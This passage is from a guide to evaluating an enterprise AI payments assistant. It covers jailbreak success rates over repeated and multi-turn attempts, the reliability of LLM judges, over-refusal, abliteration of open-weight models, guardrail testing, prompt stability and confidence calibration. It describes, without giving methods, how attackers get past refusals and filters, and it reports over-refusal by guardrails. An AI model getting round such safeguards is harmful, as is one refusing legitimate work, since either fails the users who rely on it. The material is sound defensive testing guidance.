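A single-try rate is therefore not enough to work out how often a persistent attacker could succeed. Testers have to try each request repeatedly and count how many requests succeed at least once. If they only resend the same message at a temperature of zero, they will usually get the same answer and learn little more from 50 tries than from one. An attacker who learns from each refusal, however, can do better than 64%.

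The company can also partly control the number of attempts a user gets. If it locks an account after five refused requests, the 64% in the independent case falls to about 10%. Locking works better against clerks with personal logins than against customers who can open a new session.

Studies also differ in what they count as one attempt. Chang and colleagues asked whether a whole conversation achieved its goal. Conley and Chang counted each attack within a conversation separately, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks. Their multi-turn success rate for GPT-5.4 was 24.68%. That could mean that attacks succeeded in about a quarter of the conversations, if the successes were bunched together, or in all of them, if the successes were spread out.

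The same tester can get different results from the same model. When Cisco tested gpt-oss-20b again in 2026, it reported attack success rates of 14.17% for single-turn attacks and 79.59% for multi-turn attacks, both about twice the rates in the 2025 study. The public weights had not changed since August 2025, so the tests probably caused the difference.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a multi-turn benchmark, deals with the problem by reporting success after one, five and ten tries. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the attacker's budget as the cost in money of reliably breaking each model. A company can state the budget in the result: "For 12 of 80 goals, at least one of ten conversations of up to eight messages got a harmful reply."

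### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

When the harm is an action, such as scheduling a payment, testers can check the payment system's records to see whether it happened. Text is harder to grade, and automated attacks produce thousands of replies, so testers usually rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

The choice of judge can change the measured attack success rate. After ten tries, *MultiBreak* succeeded against every model more than 88% of the time according to one judge and at least 78% of the time according to another.

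Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic judges with human labels. On a set of 330 answers, the best judge agreed with people 95% of the time. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, gives one overall verdict and agreed 85.5% of the time. Its percentages imply these counts:

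| | Judge said harmful | Judge said harmless |
|---|---|---|
| People said harmful (73) | 55 | 18 |
| People said harmless (257) | 30 | 227 |

The judge would report a success rate of 26%, against 22% according to people. The two are close only because the 18 misses offset some of the 30 false alarms. The formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give shows what would happen with other models:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

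Here the judge caught 75% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 12% of harmless ones. If those error rates held, a model with a true rate of 2% would appear to have 13%, and one with a true rate of 60% would appear to have 50%. Safe models would look worse than they are and unsafe models would look better, so a company could fix most of a problem and see only part of the improvement in its test results. The effect would probably be smaller for a model that mostly refuses, because Mu's 330 answers left out plain refusals, which are easier to grade.

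Judges also make different errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because the judge wrongly marks more of the second model's answers as harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful after attacks on four open-weight models. People agreed that the answer was harmful in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. The selection makes judges look worse than they would on ordinary replies, because it contains no answers that the original judge passed. But flagged answers are the ones testers count when they calculate an attack success rate.

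False alarms inflate the attack success rate more when each request is tried many times. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on about 40% of requests after 50 independent tries at each. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples very large numbers of replies had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

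### Checking the judge on a labelled sample

A company can check a judge with a few days of human work. Suppose the judge flagged 200 of the 2,000 replies from the company's test.

1. Draw 100 replies at random from the flagged ones and 100 from the rest.
2. Have two people label each reply by the written rule, without seeing the judge's verdict. If they often disagree with each other, the rule needs rewriting.
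3. Count the errors in each group. Say that people confirm 60 of the 100 flagged replies and find 2 harmful ones among the 100 that the judge passed.
4. Scale up. The 200 flagged replies contain about 120 harmful ones, and the other 1,800 contain about 36. The corrected total is 156, or 7.8%, against the judge's 10%.

The 36 is rough because it comes from only two replies, but leaving it out would mean assuming that the judge never misses anything. If the company compares two models, or a model with and without guardrails, it needs a sample from each. It should also record the judge's version and instructions, because a new judge can change the rate even when the model hasn't changed. Some judges refuse to grade harmful text, so Mu used one with its refusals removed.

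### Harmless requests that the assistant refuses

A model that refuses every request has the best possible attack success rate, 0%. Testers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

The best source of legitimate test requests is the company's own work. Past messages from the accounts department, with names and account numbers removed, will include questions that sound suspicious but aren't. A clerk may need to know how fraudsters forge invoices, who can approve a payment above the limit, or how to record an order that really did arrive in two deliveries. Someone from the department should confirm that each request is legitimate. Partial answers also count as refusals if the clerk still can't finish the job.

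Guardrails can cause over-refusal too. According to Ubicloud, the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first blocked the message "hello" and flagged the word "cancer". Developers also test for this problem when models use tools. For example, the agent tests in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-weight models, include both harmless and malicious tasks.

The harm from over-refusal depends on how many legitimate requests there are. If the department sends 10,000 a month, a stricter filter that raises false refusals from 1% to 3% blocks another 200 of them. That may be acceptable if the filter stops a fraudulent payment, but not if it only stops an occasional rude reply.

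### Do these tests matter if anyone can remove the refusals?

A reasonable objection to testing an open-weight model's refusals is that abliteration can remove them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* says this is probably possible for every open-weight model. On this view, a low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety, because a determined attacker would use an altered copy.

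The objection is strong when a developer is deciding whether to release the weights, but a company that adopts the model faces a different question. Its clerks and customers normally reach the model through its service, where they can type messages but can't edit the weights. Someone who wants general help with a crime can download an altered copy elsewhere, and no test at the company will prevent that. But an altered copy doesn't give that person the company's customer prices, its payment tool or a reply under its name, so tests should concentrate on harms that depend on the company's own data, tools or name.

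The objection does apply to employees who administer the servers, since they could replace the weights or turn off the filters. Red-teaming the model does not protect against them. The company needs access controls and regular checks of the file hashes.

### With and without guardrails

The testers should run the same attacks on the bare model and on the complete assistant with its guardrails, because the results can differ greatly. Ubicloud cites Anthropic's own tests, in which filters on inputs and outputs cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Cisco tested only bare models in its 2026 study of gpt-oss. It expects lower rates in applications with proper controls, but it didn't measure those rates.

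Users interact with the complete assistant, so the company should use its results to decide whether to deploy it. The bare model's results show how much protection remains if a filter breaks, somebody misconfigures it or an attack gets past it. They also help the company tell whether the model or the filter is stopping attacks, and which has become weaker if the success rate rises after an update.

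A company can't work out the combined result from separate tests of the model and the filter. Suppose attacks succeed against the bare model 20% of the time and the filter catches 90% of harmful answers in its own test. The combined rate would be 2% if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also hide the answer from the filter, which would make the rate higher. The attacker in the second test should also be free to adapt to the filter instead of only replaying attacks that worked on the bare model.

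A company that uses a hosting provider may be unable to test the model without the provider's filters. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who introduced Cisco's public security leaderboard, note that some cloud providers apply filters that nobody can switch off. In that case, the company should record the result as a test of the provider's service rather than the model alone.

### Fixing failures and testing again

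After grading, the testers sort the failures by the damage they could do and look for the simplest reliable fix. A clearer system prompt may stop careless misuse, but a determined user can often persuade the model to ignore it, and a filter is harder to get around in this way. For the worst harms, it is better not to leave the decision to the model. For example, if the payment system itself adds up invoices from the same supplier and applies the approval limit to the total, splitting an invoice no longer avoids the limit, even if the assistant gives bad advice.

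The testers then rerun the successful attacks, along with new variations, because a fix may block only the exact wording they used. They also rerun the harmless requests, since a stricter prompt or filter can easily increase over-refusal.

A company should keep every successful attack in a permanent test set, including attacks on models it no longer uses. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a bypass known from an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that runs its own copy can't count on the developer to repair such a weakness remotely, so it has to block the attack outside the model or install a new version and test that.

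For later releases, Conley and Chang suggest a review whenever the success rate for one of the most effective types of attack rises by more than 3 percentage points. They chose that threshold to exceed the margin of error in tests of about 2,000 prompts per model. With 100 prompts, a rise of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

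## Do the answers hold when the prompt is reworded or repeated?

Prompt-stability tests measure how often an assistant's answer to the same question changes. The answer can change for three reasons, so testers should vary one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same prompt runs again | Everything | Two clerks paste in the same question and get different answers |
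| The user's wording | The system prompt and the correct answer | A clerk misspells a word or puts the supplier's name first |
| The company's system prompt | The users' messages | Someone adds a line asking for shorter replies |

Sampling causes most of the variation between identical runs, although the inference engine can add some even at a temperature of zero. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of models that advise on cancer treatment, cites one study in which 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent when repeated and another in which all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were. Both models are old and the two studies used different patients, so these figures can't be used to predict how consistent a current model will be.

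A model that gives the same answer each time a prompt is repeated may still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers asked models to pick 20 genes from the same table with two similar prompts. Some models chose almost entirely different genes for the two prompts, even when repeating each prompt gave very stable results. However, the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the change may have been a reasonable response to a different request, which a stability test has to rule out.

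### Building variants from real messages

A prompt variant rewords or reformats a prompt without changing the correct answer. As in the over-refusal tests, the accounts department's past messages are good starting material, once someone has recorded the correct answers. Testers should look at how clerks write, then make one kind of change at a time so they can trace a failure to its cause. The original question might be "Does invoice 4471 from Harlow Steel match its purchase order?"

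| Change | Variant |
|---|---|
| Typos | Does invocie 4471 from Harlow Steel match its purchse order? |
| Spacing | The same words with double spaces and a line break, as if pasted from an email |
| Order | Harlow Steel, invoice 4471: does it match its purchase order? |
| Paraphrase | Please check whether Harlow Steel's invoice 4471 agrees with its purchase order. |

Rewording a prompt should leave amounts, invoice numbers, names and words such as "not" intact. A clerk who types 4417 by mistake has asked about a different invoice, which calls for a separate test. Published rewording methods can also change the meaning. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions in five ways: paraphrase, added background, a new style, typos, and deliberate vagueness with words such as "roughly". Adding "roughly" can change the correct answer, because an invoice that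 is two euros too high may roughly match its order but not match it exactly.

In *Brittlebench*, a study led by Meta, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a variant of a prompt if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. They used human reviewers and an LLM judge to check the four riskiest kinds of change. The judge rejected only 5 of 2,400 examples. Such failures occurred when a change damaged critical words, for instance by splitting the phrase "greater than".

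In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) dropped 115 of their 251 groups of related questions after an audit found faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task. A company can check its own variants by giving each one to a colleague who hasn't seen the original. If the colleague's answer differs from the recorded one, the variant needs fixing or removing.

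### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues applied four groups of changes to existing benchmarks:

- word-level changes, such as typos, missing short words, extra spaces, and split or merged words;
- padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt;
- added context, such as a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanation of the question;
- paraphrases by GPT-4o, which changed the vocabulary, the sentence structure or anything it liked.

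The study tested two closed models and six open-weight ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. These cover general knowledge, science, common misconceptions, mathematics and logic. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost to the most damaging change in each group.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
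|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The study found that accuracy dropped by up to about 21 percentage points. The largest drop was for Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the prompt was put in quotation marks. Typos and spacing changes lowered every model's accuracy, while paraphrases barely affected any model except GPT-5.

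The gap between typos and paraphrases is probably smaller in an office. The typo test gave each word a 50% chance of an error, and few clerks make that many. GPT-4o's paraphrases may also have been tidier than the original questions, and so easier to answer than a hurried clerk's rewording.

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. One wording is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two models with close scores. But the 63% includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so it doesn't show that models usually moved far in the ranking.

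Models can also copy errors from the prompt into their output. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes to the prompt cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1%. Models often copied words that these changes had split into their code, which then failed to run. A payments assistant could similarly copy a misspelled supplier name into a search.

### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

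Some questions are hard in any wording, while others switch between right and wrong. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the results. Suppose testers ask the assistant four questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 100% |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 100% |
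| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 50% |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0% |

Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. The average is 0.625, and the total variance is 0.625 × (1 − 0.625), or 0.234. This splits into two parts:

- The prompt part is the average of p × (1 − p) over the questions, where p is a question's pass rate. Only question 3 contributes, so the prompt part is 0.25 / 4, or 0.0625.
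- The item part is the remaining 0.172, which reflects differences in difficulty between questions.

Brittleness is the prompt part divided by the total, which is about 27% here. In the study, it was roughly half for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the closed ones.

A model can have high brittleness and still make few errors. If it always gets 99 of 100 questions right and gets the last one right in half its wordings, its accuracy is 99.5% but its brittleness is about 50%. Brittleness also rises if testers make harsher changes to the prompts. Brittleness is useful for comparing models on the same variants, but it isn't a sufficient basis for a company's pass mark.

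Romanou and colleagues also ran each wording only once, so they could not separate the effect of rewording from sampling noise. They therefore describe the prompt part as an upper bound on the effect of wording. In the example, wordings C and D may always fail on question 3, or all four wordings may fail half the time by chance. A company can tell these cases apart by running each wording several times. The wording is the likely cause if A passes all five of its runs and C fails all five, while sampling is the likely cause if both pass about half the time.

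### Which numbers to report

The same grid gives four measures of stability:

- Average accuracy, over all questions and wordings, is 62.5%.
- Worst-variant accuracy, the score under the least successful wording, is 50%.
- Spread, the gap between the best and worst wordings, is 25 percentage points.
- The share of questions answered correctly on all four tries is 50%.

A small spread between wordings can hide a lot of instability. If each of the four wordings failed on a different question, every wording would score 75% and the spread would be zero, yet no question would pass in all four. Sadrieh (2026) found in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, that 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the particular pairing of wording and example, so there may be no single bad wording for the company to avoid.

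Testers can also measure consistency across repeated runs by estimating the probability that a model succeeds on all of k tries. If c of n runs are correct, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k correct runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs, or C(c, k) / C(n, k). For example, if five of six runs are correct and k is 4, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and 5 of them contain only correct runs, so the estimate is 33%. The same six runs give a single-try accuracy of 83% and an estimated 100% chance of at least one success in four tries.

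Which of these matters depends on who sees the answer. A clerk who notices an odd reply can ask again, so a model that is usually right may be good enough. An assistant that schedules payments unattended handles similar cases repeatedly, with nobody to choose the best of several answers.

Suppose the assistant processes a monthly invoice from each of 100 suppliers and is right 95% of the time. If it always fails on the same five suppliers, the company can find them in a test and send their invoices to a person. The other 95 will have a year without errors. If each invoice instead has an independent 5% chance of failure, only about 54 suppliers will, on average, have a year without errors (0.95^12), and a correct result for a supplier in January is little evidence that February's will be correct. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so only repeated tests can show which one the company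 has.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google applied this measure to questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their test has 136 groups, each with one original question and three close variants. The variants require the same skill but sometimes have different correct answers. The researchers ran each of the 544 questions six times on 18 closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each.

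The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small gaps between models also widened under this stricter requirement. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

Failures clustered on certain questions. If they had been independent, the drop would have been much larger, because a model with a 97% success rate per try would succeed 16 times in a row only about 61% of the time. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. A company that tests each question once would find most of the questions that a model always gets wrong, but could easily miss those it gets wrong only sometimes.

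These percentages don't predict how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly during development. Images, which appeared in 58% of the questions, also made the test harder, and mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On text-only groups, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time. A result on typed text therefore won't cover the scanned invoices an accounts department receives.

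The amount of reasoning also affected reliability. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on the 16-answer measure at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low effort. On visual tasks, the difference was about 3 points. If a company plans to limit reasoning to save money, it should run its stability tests with that limit.

### Is the model unstable, or the scoring?

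Researchers have known about prompt sensitivity for years. Sadrieh cites work by Sclar and colleagues, first released in 2023 and published in 2024, which found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Some scoring programs accept only one exact wording and mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently. Others ignore the written reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. The team tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with the usual scoring and 0.005 with an LLM judge. A careful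 rule-based scorer for mathematics also gave stable results, so the improvement doesn't depend on using an LLM judge.

This is good evidence against taking the largest reported gaps at face value, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable. When people graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the ARC questions, 14% of the questions switched between right and wrong depending on the template. Over all six benchmarks, 27% did. Average accuracy can stay almost the same when these changes cancel out.

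Using a judge also adds another model that may be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) makes this point in reply to Hua and colleagues and recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity instead of assuming it has none.

Scoring may explain part of the Brittlebench results too, because the researchers accepted only answers inside a specified tag. When the prompt included worked examples, quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 10.7%. Guessing would usually score well above that on multiple-choice questions, so many of the model's answers were probably missing or in the wrong format.

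A correct answer in the wrong format can still be a failure, because the next program may be unable to read it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends automated format checks for this reason. Testers should record separately whether the application could read each answer and whether the answer was right, because the consequences can differ. In a payment system, for example, an unreadable answer usually delays a payment, while a wrong one can send money to the wrong place.

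### Sensitivity depends on the task

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three tasks. Replacing words with synonyms cut accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.7 percentage points, while changing the sentence structure cut it by 1.6. On a clinical task with free-text answers, synonyms lowered scores by at most 2.5 points out of 50 for every model except the smallest.

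The MMLU result seems to conflict with Brittlebench, where changes of vocabulary did little harm to most models. One likely reason is that Kostić and colleagues also replaced words in the answer options. In their example, "hierarchy of needs", the established name of a psychological theory, became "ladder of necessities", which might make even a person who knew the theory hesitate. "Purchase order" is a similar fixed term in an accounts department, so replacing it with "buying request" would make a poor variant of a test prompt.

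Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reports that models answering medical exam questions usually handled simple word substitutions but often failed when the sentence order changed. In one example, reordering a patient's description changed a correct diagnosis of chronic lung disease to an incorrect one of fluid in the lungs. The models tested, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are old, so the failure rates may not apply to current ones.

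Consistency also depends on the kind of question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave their most common answer across variants of a prompt. The average was 85% for factual questions and 79% for questions about opinions or values. Reordering the answer options had by far the largest effect, reducing consistency to 41%, compared with 91% for paraphrases. Testers who shuffle options need to compare the content of the chosen options rather than their letters, or a model that always picks the same answer will look unstable.

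Results from one task are therefore weak evidence about which prompt variants a company can skip on another. The company should start with a few variants of every kind, then write more of the kinds that cause failures.

### Changes to the system prompt

A small edit to the system prompt can help with one task and harm another. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, GPT-4o detected 32% of breathing tubes on chest X-rays with a minimal instruction and 80% when asked to reason step by step. But for a type of heart catheter, the minimal instruction raised detection from 40% to 60%.

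Editing a prompt can also change the kind of error a model makes. Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026), in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, found that models gave stable answers to repeated dental questions, but that assigning them a professional role shifted the balance between false positives and false negatives, sometimes for the worse. After an edit, the payments assistant could keep the same overall accuracy while approving more bad invoices and querying fewer good ones. Testers should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

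Many applications insert the current date into the system prompt, so the prompt changes without anyone editing it. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that inserting the date altered scores and rankings across nine models about as much as rewording the system prompt did. The company should run some tests with different dates, including the end of a month and the end of a year. Rewording a tool's description can also change which tool the model calls, so the company should treat it as a change to the prompt.

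If the tests show that answers are unstable, clearer instructions may help. Xie and colleagues found that prompts with specialist terms and explicit instructions gave steadier results, and that rewriting prompts this way reduced variation on coding tasks by 41%. For example, "Compare the quantity, unit price and total with the purchase order" is likely to work better than "check the invoice". The application can also replace free text with a button that always sends the same tested question, although supplier documents will still vary. Ordinary code is safer for comparing the amounts, because its result doesn't depend on how the clerk words the request.

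## When can the model's confidence be trusted on the company's own task?

A company can use an accuracy figure to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to find them. If the payments assistant matches 90% of invoices to the right purchase order, about 100 of every 1,000 matches are wrong. A company that can't tell which ones has to check all 1,000 or accept the losses. With a confidence score for each match, it can process the highest-scoring matches automatically and have a clerk check the rest.

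A model's confidence scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Model cards are unlikely to show whether a model is calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the published reports on nine recent models and model families, including Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 and gpt-oss, and found no calibration results in any of them.

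### Where a confidence score comes from

| Source | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Combine the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer | An engine or provider that returns them |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model how sure it is | Nothing beyond ordinary text output |
| Agreement | Ask several times and count how often the most common answer appears | A temperature above zero, and several times the computing cost |
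| Trained predictor | Train a separate, often much smaller, model on past answers marked right or wrong | Labelled answers, and any other data the predictor uses |

A company that runs the weights itself can use all four, because vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp can return token probabilities. A hosting provider may not pass them on, but a customer can check with a single test request. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the unavailability of token probabilities as one reason why researchers use agreement instead.

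Some ways of combining token probabilities can hide an uncertain token. Suppose an account number takes 13 tokens, and the model gives 12 of them a probability of 99% and one a probability of 50%. The geometric mean is 94%, which looks safe even though one part of the number was close to a guess. The lowest value, 50%, exposes the problem, so it is usually the better choice for a field in which every digit counts.

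The probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of fixed answers from five open-weight models after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The probabilities measured after the original prompt were also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The application should therefore save the probabilities when the model writes the answer, instead of resubmitting the answer later to get them.

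### Measuring calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, testers group answers by confidence and plot each group's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If the payments assistant assigns 95% confidence to matches that are right 70% of the time, the point for those matches lies 25 percentage points below the diagonal, which means the assistant is overconfident.

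Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (p − y)²

Lower is better for both measures. A third, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones and 1 if they separate them perfectly.

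A low ECE can hide a useless score. The table compares two assistants that each process 1,000 invoices and get 900 right.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90% on every invoice | 99% on 800 invoices, 60% on 200 |
| Right answers | 900 of 1,000 | 784 of the 800, 116 of the 200 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.012 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Assistant A has a perfect ECE, but its scores don't show which invoices to check first. Assistant B is slightly overconfident, yet 84 of its 100 errors are among the 200 invoices it marked as doubtful. A company should therefore report AUROC or the Brier score along with ECE, and look at the diagram.

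ECE is also unreliable in small samples. If a model is right 90% of the time, its accuracy on a group of 20 answers will often be 85% or 95%, so even a perfectly calibrated model appears to have some error. The result depends too on how testers divide the answers into groups.

Comparing models is harder still, because a more accurate model tends to get a better ECE and Brier score even if its confidence is no more informative. If two models always report 100% confidence, the one with fewer errors scores better on both. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for differences in accuracy and found that this often changed which model ranked as better calibrated. In some settings, the ranking reversed in 53% of comparisons between small and large models.

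### Which source works best?

Studies disagree, partly because the tasks differ. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open-weight models grade students' science answers. The models' stated confidence was the best calibrated measure, with an average expected calibration error of 0.166, against 0.229 for agreement among five samples and 0.235 for token probabilities. But none of the three separated right from wrong grades well, with average AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. All five samples agreed in nearly 90% of cases, so agreement was little help in choosing which grades to check.

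A study by the Singapore bank OCBC, *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the payments assistant. It used Qwen3.6-27B and a closed Google model to read fields from invoices and advertising orders. Stated confidence and agreement had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.74. Agreement failed because many errors were systematic, so the model returned the same wrong value every time. An assistant that always fails on the same five suppliers will likewise appear confident about them.

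Jin and colleagues then trained a predictor on signals from outside the model's judgement. These included whether the text was legible, whether the value was where that field usually appears, whether the net amount and tax added up to the total, and whether a second model read the same value. The predictor's AUROC was about 0.91 on real invoices and 0.99 or higher on synthetic ones. With errors limited to 10%, it let the bank's system approve 49% to 72% of fields automatically, compared with 0.1% to 7.0% using the models' confidence signals. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar AUROC of 0.928 for a predictor tested on invoices, though Kumar works for a company that sells financial software.

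Token probabilities can also work well as a measure of confidence. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026), the lowest token probability in each field had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97. That model had extra training on the task, so a model without it may do worse.

Stated confidence is the easiest measure to try, but small models often give almost the same answer every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. A company can check its own model for this in an afternoon by plotting the percentages it gives for a hundred invoices.

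### When should an answer go to a person?

Suppose a clerk's review costs $2 and an undetected error costs $50 on average. Automating an answer with error probability e has an expected cost of $50 × e, which is less than $2 only if e is below 4%. If the model's confidence scores were perfectly calibrated, the company could automate every answer scored above 96%.

The company has to test the model's confidence on its own invoices. Suppose 20 of 200 answers marked "96% or more" are wrong. The true error rate in that group is then about 10%, so automating costs $5 per answer, compared with $2 for review. For the whole group, the company would pay $400 for review instead of losing $1,000 to errors.

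At the same costs, better separation makes Assistant B cheaper to use than Assistant A, even though B has the worse ECE. Assistant A's invoices all carry a 10% risk of error, so the company reviews all 1,000 for $2,000. With Assistant B, it can automate the 800 confident answers, whose 16 errors cost $800, and review the other 200 for $400, for a total of $1,200.

A group of answers can have an average error rate below 4% and still include answers that should not be automated. If 800 answers have a 1% risk of error and 200 have an 8% risk, the average is 2.4%, but automating the 200 costs $800, twice the cost of reviewing them. Testers should check the answers just above the confidence threshold separately, because errors are likely to be concentrated there.

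Reviewers also miss errors, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) adjusts the rule to account for this. An answer should go to review if its probability of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. If r is 1%, the threshold in the example falls from 96% to 95%, because review prevents less damage. A company can estimate r by putting some known errors in the review queue.

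The loss also depends on the invoice. If an error would cost $5,000, automation saves money only when the risk of error is below 0.04%, and a test on a few hundred invoices can't establish a rate that low. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends fixed limits instead of prices for severe harms. For example, the company could have a person review every payment to a new bank account, whatever the model's confidence.

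A payment also requires several fields to all be right. If the supplier, account number, amount, currency and due date each have an independent 2% chance of error, almost 10% of invoices contain at least one error. To account for this, the land-records study gives each page the confidence of its least certain field.

Abbas and colleagues list alternatives to human review for a doubtful answer, such as asking for missing information, consulting another source or calling a stronger model. When the assistant does send an invoice to a clerk, it should show the extracted value beside the relevant part of the document, as Lonkar suggests, so that the clerk checks the evidence instead of just accepting the answer.

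A strict threshold may leave little to automate. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that when they limited errors to 5%, only about 11% to 20% of grades qualified, even in their best runs. If the payments assistant does no better, the company must still pay to review at least four in five invoices, which may remove most of the expected savings.

### Correcting the scores on a labelled sample

If the scores rank answers well but are too high, a company can correct them using answers that people have marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling does this with one number, T. It converts each confidence p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), divides by T and converts the result back to a probability. Testers choose the T that best fits the labelled answers. With T = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%, and 90% becomes 75%. This T is separate from the engine's sampling temperature.

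Temperature scaling became a standard method after Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident. A few hundred labelled answers are usually enough to fit it, if they include a reasonable number of errors. If only 5% of 300 answers are wrong, the fit depends on 15 errors. The method keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't help Assistant A, which gives every answer the same score.

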